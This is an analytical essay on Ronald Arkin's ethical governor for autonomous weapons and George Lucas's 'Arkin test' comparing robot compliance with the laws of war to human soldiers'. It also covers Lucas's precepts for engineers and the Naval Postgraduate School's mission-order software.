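# George R. Lucas Jr. on Ronald Arkin's ethical governor and the "Arkin test" for military robots

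## Arkin's proposal for robots that obey the laws of war, 2006–2010

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without a further human decision. In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that such weapons could one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and he designed software to hold them to those laws. The best-known part, the ethical governor, checks each lethal action a robot proposes against coded rules and blocks any action that breaks one. The military ethicist George R. Lucas Jr. later turned Arkin's comparison with soldiers into a performance standard for engineers, which he named the "Arkin test". It requires a robot to comply with the laws of war at least as well as humans doing the same task in similar circumstances.

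Arkin was Regents' Professor of computer science at Georgia Tech, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory. The US Army Research Office funded the three-year project, which began in July 2006. Arkin (2009) summed it up in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. Lucas held a chair in ethics at the US Naval Academy and taught ethics and public policy at the Naval Postgraduate School. In 2011 both men co-wrote *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* with Marchant, Allenby and others. The law review article called for a national and international debate on governing lethal robots before anyone deployed them.

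### The rules at stake

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how wars may be fought. Distinction, which some writers call discrimination, is the rule that only combatants and military objects may be attacked. Proportionality is the rule that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage sought. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given operation, and they are often stricter than the law.

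Suppose a patrol takes fire from a rifleman on a farmhouse roof. The principle of distinction allows the patrol to shoot the rifleman but not the farmer in the yard. If a family is sheltering inside, the principle of proportionality requires a commander considering bombing the house to weigh their likely deaths against the military value of killing one rifleman. If the rules of engagement forbid air strikes on villages, the commander cannot order the bombing even if the laws of war would allow it.

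### Why Arkin thought robots could do better

Arkin told the *New York Times* in November 2008 that his hypothesis was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can," and the publisher of his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* repeats the statement. His argument starts from human failings. He wrote in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. He listed the usual explanations for war crimes: revenge after heavy losses, turnover among commanders, unclear orders, very young troops, frustration, and the pleasure some people take in the power to kill.

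Arkin took his figures, both there and in a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, from a US Army survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. The results are in the fourth report of the Surgeon General's Mental Health Advisory Team, dated 17 November 2006.

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
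| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, which in this survey meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life or to get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels.

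The finding that links anger to misconduct helps Arkin most, because machines do not get angry. The other results support a weaker conclusion than he needed. Most of them record attitudes, and the one figure on conduct covers kicks and broken property, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of unlawful killing. Arkin also cited a Vietnam-era study in which every man in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the killing of noncombatants, but the study's figures do not separate witnesses from participants. In addition, the Army's respondents were fighting an insurgency, and Arkin did not expect his robots to be ready for that kind of war any time soon.

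Against this record Arkin set six reasons to expect better of robots:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, and a commander can sacrifice it.
- Future sensors, such as radars that see through walls, should observe a battlefield better than human eyes do.
- Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud judgment, above all fear and anger.
- A robot need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the habit under stress of bending new information to fit what one already believes. Arkin thought this contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in 1988.
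- Computers can combine more information from more sources before firing than a person could in the time available.
- A robot working alongside soldiers could record and report violations, and its presence alone might deter some.

These advantages are not equally certain. A robot lacks fear almost automatically because it is a machine, but better perception has to be invented. The other advantages depend heavily on perception, since a robot without fear can still mistake a farmer for a rifleman. Holding fire when in doubt helps only if the robot's uncertainty is high in the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

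Arkin qualified his claim more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He believed that an autonomous system could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, but not perfectly. He called his own first steps "very preliminary". In the later essay, he wrote that the standard was attainable "but not soon and not easily". Even then, he expected robots to meet it chiefly under "bounded morality", meaning narrow missions in highly specific situations, with robots supplementing human troops. He expected this in wars between states before counterinsurgency. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, and in *Military Robotics and the Robotics Community's Responsibility*, a 2011 viewpoint, he wrote that he was "not averse" to banning lethal autonomous systems outright.

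Arkin kept to the goal of building a class of robots that would obey the law better than soldiers "under comparable circumstances", ideally with no loss of effectiveness on the mission. The other half of his project was an opinion survey, closed in October 2007, of military personnel, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Arkin reported that 66 percent of participants wanted higher ethical standards for a robot than for a soldier, though more of the military respondents and policymakers favored the same standard for both. Respondents were typically Western men in their twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the general public thought, although one would have expected that group to favor lenient standards for robots.

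### The ethical governor

Arkin described the software in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and his laboratory later built a working prototype of the governor. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the motors and weapons that carry them out. He said its purpose was to force a second opinion before any lethal act.

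Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make in a given situation, such as turning, climbing, continuing to watch or firing. Let L be the set of lethal responses in P, and U the set of lethal responses that are unethical because they break the coded rules. The permissible responses are everything in P outside U, which includes all nonlethal responses and the lethal ones that satisfy the rules. If the controller proposes a response in U, the governor replaces it with a null response, so the robot does not fire. The governor passes all other responses, and it does not check whether nonlethal ones are ethical.

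The hard part is working out whether a given strike belongs to U. Suppose the controller proposes to fire on a group of vehicles.

The robot's perception system labels each candidate target with a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. The mission plan sets in advance how much certainty each class requires. The robot may not attack a target below the threshold, but it may maneuver for a better look. The argument about self-preservation applies here, since an expendable machine can risk going closer. The governor turns the incoming data into plain logical statements ("target is within the kill zone", "target is near a medical facility") and produces a new set each time the controller proposes an action.

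**Prohibitions.** The governor then retrieves the rules. It keeps those from the law of armed conflict in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without permission from two people, and those from the rules of engagement in a short-term memory that changes with each mission. Each rule has a description for human readers and a logical formula for the machine. The ban on attacking cultural property, for example, becomes "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark". If the formula for even one prohibition is true, the governor forbids the strike.

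**Obligation.** Even if a strike breaks no prohibition, it can go ahead only if at least one active rule requires it, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. This is stricter than the law, which permits attacks on combatants but doesn't require them. How much this restrains a robot depends on who writes the orders, because one broadly worded obligation would cover nearly every target on the battlefield.

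Next, the software estimates civilian harm. It tests release positions for the weapon most likely to destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected "carnage", a tally of casualties and structural damage. It then checks the result against a table that limits collateral damage according to military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The table permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and even high damage at level 5. If the best position would cause too much harm, or if no position is lawful, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

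If some combination of weapon and position passes, a gateway component permits the strike with that combination. If none passes, the gateway suppresses the attack and the robot continues its mission. The planning system receives the reason for the refusal so that it or a human commander can find another course of action.

In that fourth step, the software stops searching at the first weapon whose harm the table allows. It finds the least harmful way to use that weapon, but never checks whether a smaller weapon would hurt fewer people.

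### Three companions to the governor

The governor was one of four parts in Arkin's architecture. The other three act at different moments.

*Ethical behavioral control* builds the constraints into the robot's behaviors within the controller, so that those behaviors generate only permissible lethal responses. With both components in place, the governor serves as a backstop, suppressing any impermissible response the controller still proposes.

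The *ethical adaptor* makes further strikes less likely after something has gone wrong, but it does nothing for the people already harmed. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, places it under moral emotions, apart from the governor's task of enforcement. The emotion is guilt, which the software represents as a number. The number rises when the harm observed after a strike exceeds the estimate made before it. As it passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of further classes of weapon, and at the maximum it may not use lethal force for the rest of the mission. The robot feels nothing, since Arkin borrowed only guilt's effect on later behavior.

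Arkin, Wagner and Duncan built a prototype of the *responsibility advisor* for use before a mission, described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009). It shows the operator which obligations and prohibitions will apply and requires the operator to explicitly accept responsibility for what the robot may do. The governor's procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. Arkin did not treat the machine as a moral agent, and wrote that a human must always bear the responsibility for its use.

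### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's laboratory tested the governor in MissionLab, its simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flew a hunter-killer patrol with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It was allowed to attack only inside two marked kill zones, and military necessity was set at 2 on the scale of 5. The researchers set the controller to attack every identified enemy, so only the governor could restrain it.

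In one run, the drone detects enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack.

In the other, harder run, an enemy convoy has stopped in the second kill zone, with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and the order to engage enemy convoys supplies the obligation, so the decision depends on the estimate of harm. The software starts with the GBU-12. The governor rejects release positions that would damage the hospital as unlawful. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building, because that is too much harm for a target of this priority. The search eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, though the people in the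 taxi may still die. The governor releases the bomb because the table allows a low level of collateral damage at necessity 2.

Because the software stops at the first acceptable weapon, it never considered the drone's four Hellfires once the GBU-12 bomb had passed. In the prototype's invented figures, the GBU-12 has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire has a 20 percent chance and endangers them within 20 feet. A commander worried about the taxi might have tried the Hellfires first.

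The two runs succeed as a demonstration of the mechanism. Given true statements about the scene, the governor blocked a forbidden strike and steered a permitted one away from a hospital, through steps that a person can inspect. The runs do not test Arkin's hypothesis, because no soldiers or pilots faced the same scenes for comparison, two staged cases cannot establish an error rate, and the weapon effects and the table of tolerable harm were hypothetical.

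Most importantly, the enemy was already correctly identified for the governor in both runs, as were the cemetery, the hospital and the taxi. Arkin and his colleagues called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research and argued that it would ultimately be possible. But distinction is the rule soldiers find hardest to apply under fire, and in this design the governor receives the classification of targets as an input. If a wedding party is labeled as a convoy with high certainty, the governor will pick a release position that spares the hospital and approve the strike. The roboticist Noel Sharkey would base much of his opposition on this point. In 2010, Arkin himself still listed software that could tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

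## Lucas's response and the naming of the "Arkin test", 2010–2013

Lucas encountered Arkin's argument several times before he named the "Arkin test". In April 2010 the US Naval Academy, where Lucas held his chair, hosted the McCain Conference on the ethics of new military technologies. According to ASU News' *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy*, the conference concluded a year of research by a consortium that also included the Naval Postgraduate School. Later that year the *Journal of Military Ethics* devoted a special issue to the same subject, which included Arkin's case for ethical autonomy and an opposing article by Sharkey. The issue closed with Barrett's (2010) *Executive Summary and Command Brief*, which presented the conference's advice to the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps.

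In the introduction, *Postmodern War* (2010), Lucas wrote that the new technologies might make war more common by turning it into "the path of least resistance" in political conflicts. He thought they might also make war less indiscriminate and more like police work by international coalitions. The second possibility resembles Arkin's hope, but Lucas was writing about nonlethal weapons, cyber warfare and enhanced soldiers as well as robots, and he did not commit himself to either outcome.

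The law review article that Lucas and Arkin signed with nine others in 2011 is weak evidence of what Lucas believed. Marchant and colleagues repeated Arkin's six reasons for expecting better conduct from robots, almost word for word, and credited his book, but they also wrote that they were not "defending a particular point of view on the technology". The article is more useful as a source for the wording of the test. It repeats a question that Arkin had posed in 2010, whether robots could "conform as well or better than our soldiers" to the laws of war, which Lucas turned into a requirement.

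### The test as Lucas stated it

In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) explained the name in a footnote and traced it to his own 2011 article "Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics". A robot passes the Arkin test if it complies with the legal limits on force and harm at least as effectively as human combatants would under similar circumstances. In the main text, he required systems to be "demonstrably capable of meeting or exceeding behavioral benchmarks" set by people doing similar tasks. He gave a third version in the fifth of his eleven precepts for engineers and militaries, which requires the machine to follow the law and the rules of engagement as "reliably and consistently" as people do.

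The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to field the weapon. Lucas wanted engineers and the military to build robots that met the standard if they could, and otherwise to "desist until they succeed". The phrase about similar circumstances means that a pass applies only to the kind of task tested, so matching sailors at guarding a harbor would not qualify a robot to search houses.

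The versions could also produce different results. A robot might break the rules no more often than soldiers do overall, but break them every time it meets one kind of scene, such as a funeral procession. It would pass a test of average effectiveness but might not pass a test of consistency, because soldiers' lapses are presumably more scattered, and an enemy who discovered the robot's weakness could exploit it.

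Lucas called his version "modified", and it sets a lower standard than Arkin's goal. Arkin wanted robots that would "outperform human soldiers" in obeying the law, but a robot can pass the Arkin test by matching them. Arkin repeated the higher standard in a lecture at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Lucas taught. The school's *Ethical Behavior in Lethal Autonomous Systems Expert Lectures at NPS* reports that he conceded such systems would sometimes fail, but said they would be a success if they made fewer mistakes than a human.

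If a robot only matches a soldier's conduct, civilians are no safer than before, so Arkin's humanitarian reason for building it no longer applies. Lucas gave another reason in a 2013 talk, where he described keeping American troops out of harm's way as a more important advantage of robots than their speed. On that view, a robot that behaves no better than a soldier is still worth having, because no soldier dies when the enemy destroys it.

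### Turing tests for weapons

Lucas explained the standard by analogy with the Turing test. In the version the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Lucas wrote that a robot meets the standard when its behavior is "indistinguishable from (let alone better than) human behavior" in a given context.

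The analogy suits his purpose in one respect: both tests depend only on behavior, so nobody has to settle whether the computer thinks or the robot has a conscience. But a judge who cannot tell machine from human has found only that they behave alike, while compliance with the law of armed conflict depends on whether violations occur. An example with invented numbers shows how much these two measures can differ.

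Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly shoot civilians in 4 of every 1,000 encounters, usually drivers who fail to stop. A robot in their place wrongly shoots civilians in only 2 of every 1,000, but its victims are people holding umbrellas, whom no soldier would have taken for gunmen. A judge reading accounts of the shootings could pick out the robot every time, so it fails as an imitation of a soldier even though it halves the number of victims. Suppose a second robot wrongly shoots 8 drivers in every 1,000 encounters, each in circumstances that might have fooled a soldier. A judge who sees the shootings one at a time cannot tell this robot from a person, although it wrongly shoots civilians twice as often as the soldiers do.

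Lucas's parenthesis, "let alone better than", conflicts with the Turing analogy. A robot that behaved far better than any soldier would be easy to distinguish from one, so it would fail by Turing's rule, but Lucas plainly meant it to pass. The Arkin test is therefore best read as a comparison of violations, with the Turing analogy kept only for the point about ignoring the machine's inner workings. Turing's judge needs no legal training, but whoever counts violations must decide which shootings broke the law, and a soldier's reasonable mistake about a target may have been lawful.

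In 2008, before Lucas published his footnote, the barrister and engineer Chris Elliott suggested a "military Turing test", which Engadget reported briefly in *Military Turing test to make autonomous war robots legal?* Elliott started from the rule that a weapon is illegal if it is inherently unable to distinguish civilian from military targets. A machine that showed in a test that it could pick out legitimate targets and leave others alone would escape that ban. The test covers distinction but not proportionality, so a robot could pass it and still bomb a farmhouse with a family inside to kill a rifleman it had correctly identified on the roof. Engadget does not explain how anyone would run the test.

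In a 2012 Opinio Juris blog post, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, the law professor Kenneth Anderson described an "ethical Turing Test" in which a robot would have to be indistinguishable from its "morally ideal human counterpart". This comparison avoids the flaw in Lucas's analogy, because an ideal soldier never breaks the law and neither would a machine that behaves exactly like one. But testers cannot put an ideal soldier through repeated trials and record the results. Lucas chose a standard that testers can measure, but it tolerates as many violations as real soldiers commit.

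Anderson did not recommend starting from such a test. The post announced a paper of the same name, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman 2012), which argued that autonomy would arrive in small steps. In one of its examples, a small armed robot scouts for snipers ahead of peacekeepers. At first it alerts a person, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version it attacks unless the person vetoes the attack. Later its designers cut the communications link, which an enemy could jam or hack, and the robot acts alone. A single examination for a finished "robot soldier" would come too late to govern the earlier versions. The Arkin test suits this gradual development better than Anderson's test, because testers can compare each version with people doing the same part of the job.

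Ian Henderson, who was writing about the reliability of weapons, commented on Anderson's post. He asked how confident one must be that technology to identify targets will work, assuming it exists, and "to what level of reliability?" The ethical Turing test gives no usable number. Lucas's answer was the level that people reach, which an engineer could at least find out.

### The case against "machine morality"

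Lucas named the test after Arkin while criticizing the language people used to discuss Arkin's work. He thought that the vocabulary of ethics had confused the debate over new weapons. Some people used "ethics" to mean personal or cultural intuitions about right conduct, others to mean good outcomes, and others to mean simply obeying the law, so they misunderstood one another. Many engineers and soldiers dismissed anyone who raised ethical concerns as a technophobe. Lucas proposed writing the main ethical concerns into design specifications, such as a maximum rate of misidentified targets, which engineers could work to even if they dismissed a demand for a humane robot.

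Lucas also wrote that computer models of moral reasoning were "hardly impossible" but would take a formidable effort, and he expected moral deliberation to remain a human activity for the foreseeable future. Machines have no beliefs, intentions or desires, he argued, so they cannot commit war crimes, and courts can already punish the people who recklessly build or use them. He concluded, "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical". In his view, they need to be safe and reliable, with programming that conforms to the law and the rules of engagement.

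In the same passage, Lucas asked for machines that fulfill their purposes "without error or accident". That is far stricter than the Arkin test, which he introduced in the next sentence and which requires a robot only to match soldiers, who make errors. He cannot have meant both as conditions for deployment. Of the two, he defined and named only the comparison with people, which is also the only one a weapon could be shown to meet.

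In his 2014 article *Automated warfare*, Lucas gave an example of lawful behavior without moral reasoning. An unmanned underwater vehicle is watching disputed waters in the South China Sea when it finds a rival's submarine surveying the seabed. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary that is closed to military vessels. A human commander who wanted to follow would have standing orders to contact headquarters for clearance or break off. Programmers can give the vehicle the same instruction, so it can comply with the restriction without understanding the reason for it.

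This works because the moral questions are already settled in the standing orders, and a person at headquarters makes the one hard decision. Lucas called such missions "highly scripted". The example is a good argument that some military robots need no conscience. It is much less useful for thinking about an armed robot in a village, where the difficulty is recognizing who is a civilian and there may be no time to ask.

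### The Santa Clara talk

Lucas, who had once taught philosophy at Santa Clara University, spoke there on 30 September 2013 about whether a machine can have a conscience. Green summarized the talk for the university's ethics center in *Robot Morality*, and Viodi's *Robot Morality* quoted some of Lucas's remarks.

Lucas answered the title question with a definite no. He preferred to ask whether engineers could design a robot to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality. Green reported his answer to that question as "maybe", while Viodi reported that he believed it was possible. "Machines don't care," Lucas said, adding that they do not need emotions or a conscience to comply with the basic elements of law and morality. He referred to what Viodi called Arkin's "pioneering work", and to a test for machine morality drawn from it that might suit any type of robot.

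As a benchmark, he also suggested that a robot that detected AK-47 rifles in enemy territory should behave like the least experienced member of the armed forces, such as a new Army private, who would have to follow the rules of engagement. This is a lower standard than Lucas set for the underwater vehicle, which he compared with a submarine commander, but the test allows for both because the right comparison depends on who would otherwise do the task. The rifle example also leaves out a step. A robot that detects an AK-47 must still work out, as the private would, whether the person carrying it is a combatant, since a farmer may own one.

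Lucas then considered whether robots might someday judge the legal and moral side of war better than people. He said that if they could, it would seem that we should use them. Robots are never angry or racist, he argued, they just follow rules, and with sophisticated enough rules they "might actually be more moral at war than humans". The wording is Green's, so it does not prove that Lucas used the vocabulary he had criticized in print, but Lucas did accept that machines might exceed the human standard. He gave two of Arkin's reasons: robots do not get angry, and they can hold fire even when that puts them at risk of damage. This is far better evidence that he agreed with Arkin than the article they had both signed.

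Lucas said that robots could not yet handle ground fighting like that in Afghanistan at the time, and that engineers would begin with easier work such as reconnaissance or patrolling off-limits areas. When pressed, he said that lethal autonomous robots did not yet exist, that strong artificial intelligence would probably be unpredictable, and that he did not want to give his Roomba vacuum cleaner a pistol. But an article he had co-written with Marchant and others two years earlier listed the Phalanx gun, which can search for, track and fire on targets by itself, and a sea mine that launches its own torpedo as systems that already used lethal force without direct human supervision. Lucas presumably had in mind a robot that must choose among people, which neither weapon is built to do.

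### Whether Lucas described Arkin fairly

Lucas treated the dispute between Arkin and Sharkey as one about "machine morality", and cited Arkin's work to show that computer models of moral thinking were speculative. Arkin's language encouraged this reading, since he wrote of "an ethical robotic warfighter" and asked whether machines might treat people more humanely in battle than people treat each other.

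In the same article, Arkin said his primary goal was to enforce international humanitarian law. His ethical governor does only that, since an "unethical" lethal response in his design is one that breaks a coded rule. So when Lucas said that robots need to be lawful but need not be ethical, he was rejecting Arkin's word for something Lucas also wanted. "Machine morality" is a misleading description of the governor, and Lucas partly admitted this when he noted that the word "morality" was misleading for the Arkin test too.

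His complaint is stronger against the ethical adaptor, Arkin's software model of guilt. At Santa Clara, Viodi reported, the discussion turned to whether designers should build digital versions of guilt and other feelings. Lucas advised them to set aside such "speculative and highly ambitious goals" and "build something we know how to build." But all the adaptor does is restrict the robot after its strikes cause more harm than it predicted. If Arkin had called it a fault detector, Lucas would have had little reason to object, since a weapon that keeps underestimating civilian deaths is unreliable.

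Arkin and Lucas differed more on what governments should do. Arkin supported a moratorium on deployment and did not rule out a ban. Lucas called proposals to outlaw the development of autonomous weapons "premature, ill timed, and ill informed", and thought many states would ignore such a law. Their positions still overlapped, because Arkin's moratorium concerned deployment rather than development, and Lucas also wanted builders to hold back any system that could not meet the standard.

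With two co-editors, Lucas reprinted Arkin's article in a 2014 collection, Routledge's *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, alongside Sharkey's and a direct response to Arkin by the philosopher Ryan Tonkens. Arkin later explained why he thought philosophers and engineers misunderstood each other. In *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2017), written for the United Nations, he observed that philosophers take "autonomy" to imply moral agency and free will, which robots will not have for a long time, "if ever". Roboticists mean only that people have delegated a decision to a machine. Arkin and Lucas had therefore always held similar views on whether machines have a moral life.

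## Lucas's rules for engineers and the Navy school's mission software, 2013–2014

The Arkin test requires a robot to match people at the same task. Before an engineer can build a robot to that standard, somebody has to measure how well people perform, write the required performance level into the contract and settle who is responsible for the robot's mistakes. Lucas dealt with these matters in the rest of his eleven precepts. He offered the precepts as soft law, meaning agreed principles that guide conduct but are not binding. He took this approach from Marchant and his co-authors. In his 2014 article Lucas wrote of "provisional consensus", but this overstated the agreement, since several prominent critics wanted to outlaw the weapons that Precept 5 allows.

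| Precept | What Lucas proposed |
|---|---|
| 1. Mission legality | A lawful mission stays lawful when a machine replaces a person, unless the machine is or uses a weapon that the law already bans or that is evil in itself |
| 2. Unnecessary risk | A state owes its own forces every possible reduction of risk |
| 3. Moral asymmetry of adversaries | It owes its opponents no technological equality |
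| 4. Greatest proportional compliance | Forces must use the available means that promise the closest compliance with the law and the rules of engagement |
| 5. Modified Arkin test | Forces may use a machine that complies as reliably and consistently as people do in similar circumstances |
| 6. Nondelegation | Nobody may leave a decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight, and operators stay accountable |
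| 7. Due care | Builders must comply with Precepts 1–5 and test rigorously |
| 8. Product liability | Victims receive compensation for errors that occur despite due care |
| 9. Criminal negligence | Builders who willfully disregard the precepts or falsify tests face prosecution |
| 10. Benchmarking | Testers must set numerical benchmarks of human performance in advance, and the machine must meet or exceed them |
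| 11. Orientation and compliance | Everyone who builds, buys or uses these systems must attend a seminar of at least eight hours, and those who work on them must sign the precepts |

Precept 5 contains a duty as well as a permission. Lucas considered using a robot "morally required" if it was expected both to lower the risk to a state's own forces and to improve compliance with the law. A navy that had such a robot but kept sending sailors to guard a harbor would wrong both the sailors (Precept 2) and the civilians they might shoot by mistake (Precept 4).

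Lucas worded the duty more loosely than the permission. The permission depends on what a robot "can be shown" to do, while the duty depends on what its performance "promises". Read literally, the duty might require a commander to use a robot based on a forecast, so the sensible reading is that the robot must first meet the standard for permission. Precept 5 also doesn't cover a robot that protects soldiers but only matches their conduct. Precept 2, read alone, would seem to require using such a robot too.

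Under Precepts 10 and 11, testers measure how well people perform in the conditions where the robot will work, and procurement officials write the results into contracts along with the other specifications. Setting the benchmark beforehand stops a builder from choosing a comparison after the trials that makes the robot look good. But Lucas did not say how many trials a pass requires or how finely testers should sort the cases, and either choice can change the result.

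### How many trials, and of what

In an invented example, soldiers on patrol wrongly open fire in 20 of 1,000 test cases, an error rate of 2 percent, and a robot completes 100 trials without a mistake. This is weak evidence that the robot is better, because a robot with the same 2 percent error rate would have about a 13 percent chance of making no mistakes in 100 trials (0.98^100). To show with 95 percent confidence that the robot's error rate is below 2 percent, testers would need 149 trials without an error, assuming that the trials are independent and the human rate is exact. The number of trials needed rises as the human error rate falls, so if soldiers erred only once in 1,000 cases, the robot would need 2,995 trials without an error.

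Suppose a second robot goes through all 1,000 cases and makes 8 errors. Its total is much better, but 50 of the cases involved people trying to surrender.

| Type of case | Soldiers' errors | Robot's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 surrenders | 1 | 6 |
| 950 other cases | 19 | 2 |
| All 1,000 cases | 20 | 8 |

The robot passes if "similar circumstances" means patrols in general, but fails if it means patrols that meet a surrendering enemy, where it fires wrongly 12 percent of the time and the soldiers 2 percent. Its lower overall error rate also depends on how often enemies surrender. Near the end of a war, when half of all encounters might be surrenders, the same robot would make about 61 errors per 1,000 encounters, while the soldiers would still make 20.

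Sorting the cases into finer categories exposes this kind of weakness, but it leaves fewer cases in each category. With only 50 surrenders on each side, a difference of six errors to one falls just short of 95 percent confidence on a standard exact test. Clearing a robot on surrenders alone, at the same 2 percent, would take at least 149 surrenders. A benchmark under Precept 10 therefore has to specify the categories of cases, the number of trials in each and the mix expected in the field.

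### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

*Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013), a conference paper that Lucas co-wrote, set out a well-known objection, citing the philosopher Robert Sparrow. If a fully autonomous robot unlawfully kills a civilian, the commander, operator and manufacturer can each reply that the machine made the decision. Holding a machine responsible would be absurd, so nobody answers for the death. Critics who make this argument conclude that no state should field such a robot.

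The ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed classing lethal autonomous weapons with rape and biological weapons as evil in themselves, which would exclude them under Precept 1 before anyone ran an Arkin test. Lucas dismissed the proposal, saying it rested on a "largely discredited" objection about accountability. His own approach was to ask how careful the people involved with the machine had been.

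Suppose a robot shoots a farmer. If its builders tested it rigorously and in good faith, and the failure is the random kind any machine has, Precept 8 entitles the farmer's family to compensation under product liability law. If the builders skipped the tests or falsified the results, under Precept 9 they should be prosecuted for reckless endangerment or criminal negligence, or even for war crimes before the International Criminal Court. Lucas accepted that they could face the death penalty in countries that have it.

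Lucas's precepts answer the claim that nobody can ever be liable, but they work less well for the robot that shot surrendering soldiers in the example. Precept 8 covers errors that one might "reasonably and randomly" expect, but that robot's errors were systematic. Precept 9 covers recklessness, but its builders might have met an agreed benchmark for patrols in good faith. The victims' families might get money, while a soldier who knowingly did the same thing could go to prison. Lucas could reply that a machine with no intentions has had an accident, however much the result resembles a crime, but that will not satisfy anyone who thinks someone must be guilty of a wrongful killing in war.

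Soft law also cannot create crimes. Existing law already punishes some recklessness, but a legislature would have to enact much of Precept 9. That is even more true of the part of Precept 11 that makes people criminally liable for accidents if they skipped the seminar. Lucas wrote that he did not mean to preempt legislators. He returned to engineers' professional duty to avoid recklessness and negligence in his 2023 book *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*.

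### Why a pass does not let the machine decide alone

Precept 6 sharply limits what a robot may do after passing the Arkin test. Lucas credited the idea behind the precept to the philosopher Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigned to outlaw autonomous weapons. Of the three versions of Anderson and Waxman's sniper-scouting robot, the version that only alerts a person complies with Precept 6, but the version that acts alone does not, even if it makes fewer errors than any soldier. Whether the version with a human veto complies depends on what counts as "human oversight", which Lucas did not define.

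If a person must stay involved, testers should measure the robot and its supervisor together. A tired supervisor who approves everything adds no protection, and a nervous one could make a good robot perform worse. If trials showed that the robot did better alone, Precept 4 would favor removing the supervisor, but Precept 6 would forbid it. Lucas phrased Precept 6 as a flat prohibition, so it presumably takes priority. If so, he accepted Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers, but not that a robot that outperforms soldiers may act by itself.

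### Mission orders modeled on a submarine's

The software that Lucas worked on with Donald Brutzman, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee at the Naval Postgraduate School fits these precepts better than it fits Arkin's picture of a robot soldier. Brutzman and colleagues observed that military units behave lawfully by following orders and rules of engagement, so they proposed giving unmanned underwater vehicles the same kind of orders, written so that a legally responsible person could understand them and a robot could carry them out.

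Their design, the Rational Behavior Model, divides the work as a submarine's crew does. The execution level, like the enlisted sailors, moves the rudders and diving planes from moment to moment. The tactical level, like the watch officers, combines those movements into behaviors such as following a route or searching an area. It also maintains a model of the surroundings, so it is the first level to detect a broken rule. The strategic level, like the captain, selects the next task after receiving a report that the last one succeeded or failed. It does no arithmetic and does not continuously track time or position.

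The strategic level is a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. The paper's example is a mission to search two areas, take a sample and meet another vehicle.

| Task | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Meet the other vehicle in Area C | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
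| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

This mission can unfold in 18 different sequences. If the first search and the sampling both succeed, tasks 3, 4 and 5 remain, each with two outcomes, which makes 8 sequences. If the search succeeds but the sampling fails, only the return remains, which makes 2. If the first search fails, the vehicle skips the sampling, and tasks 3, 4 and 5 again make 8. A person can check all 18 at a keyboard by answering yes or no in place of the vehicle and seeing where each answer leads. A plan with loops could have infinitely many sequences, so the strategic level needs plans without them.

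Once the tests are complete, a senior mission specialist approves the orders and can reasonably accept legal responsibility for errors in them. People who cannot program can read the orders, so investigators could also use them after an accident. This answers part of Sparrow's objection in practical terms, because a named person has seen every route through the plan and signed for it.

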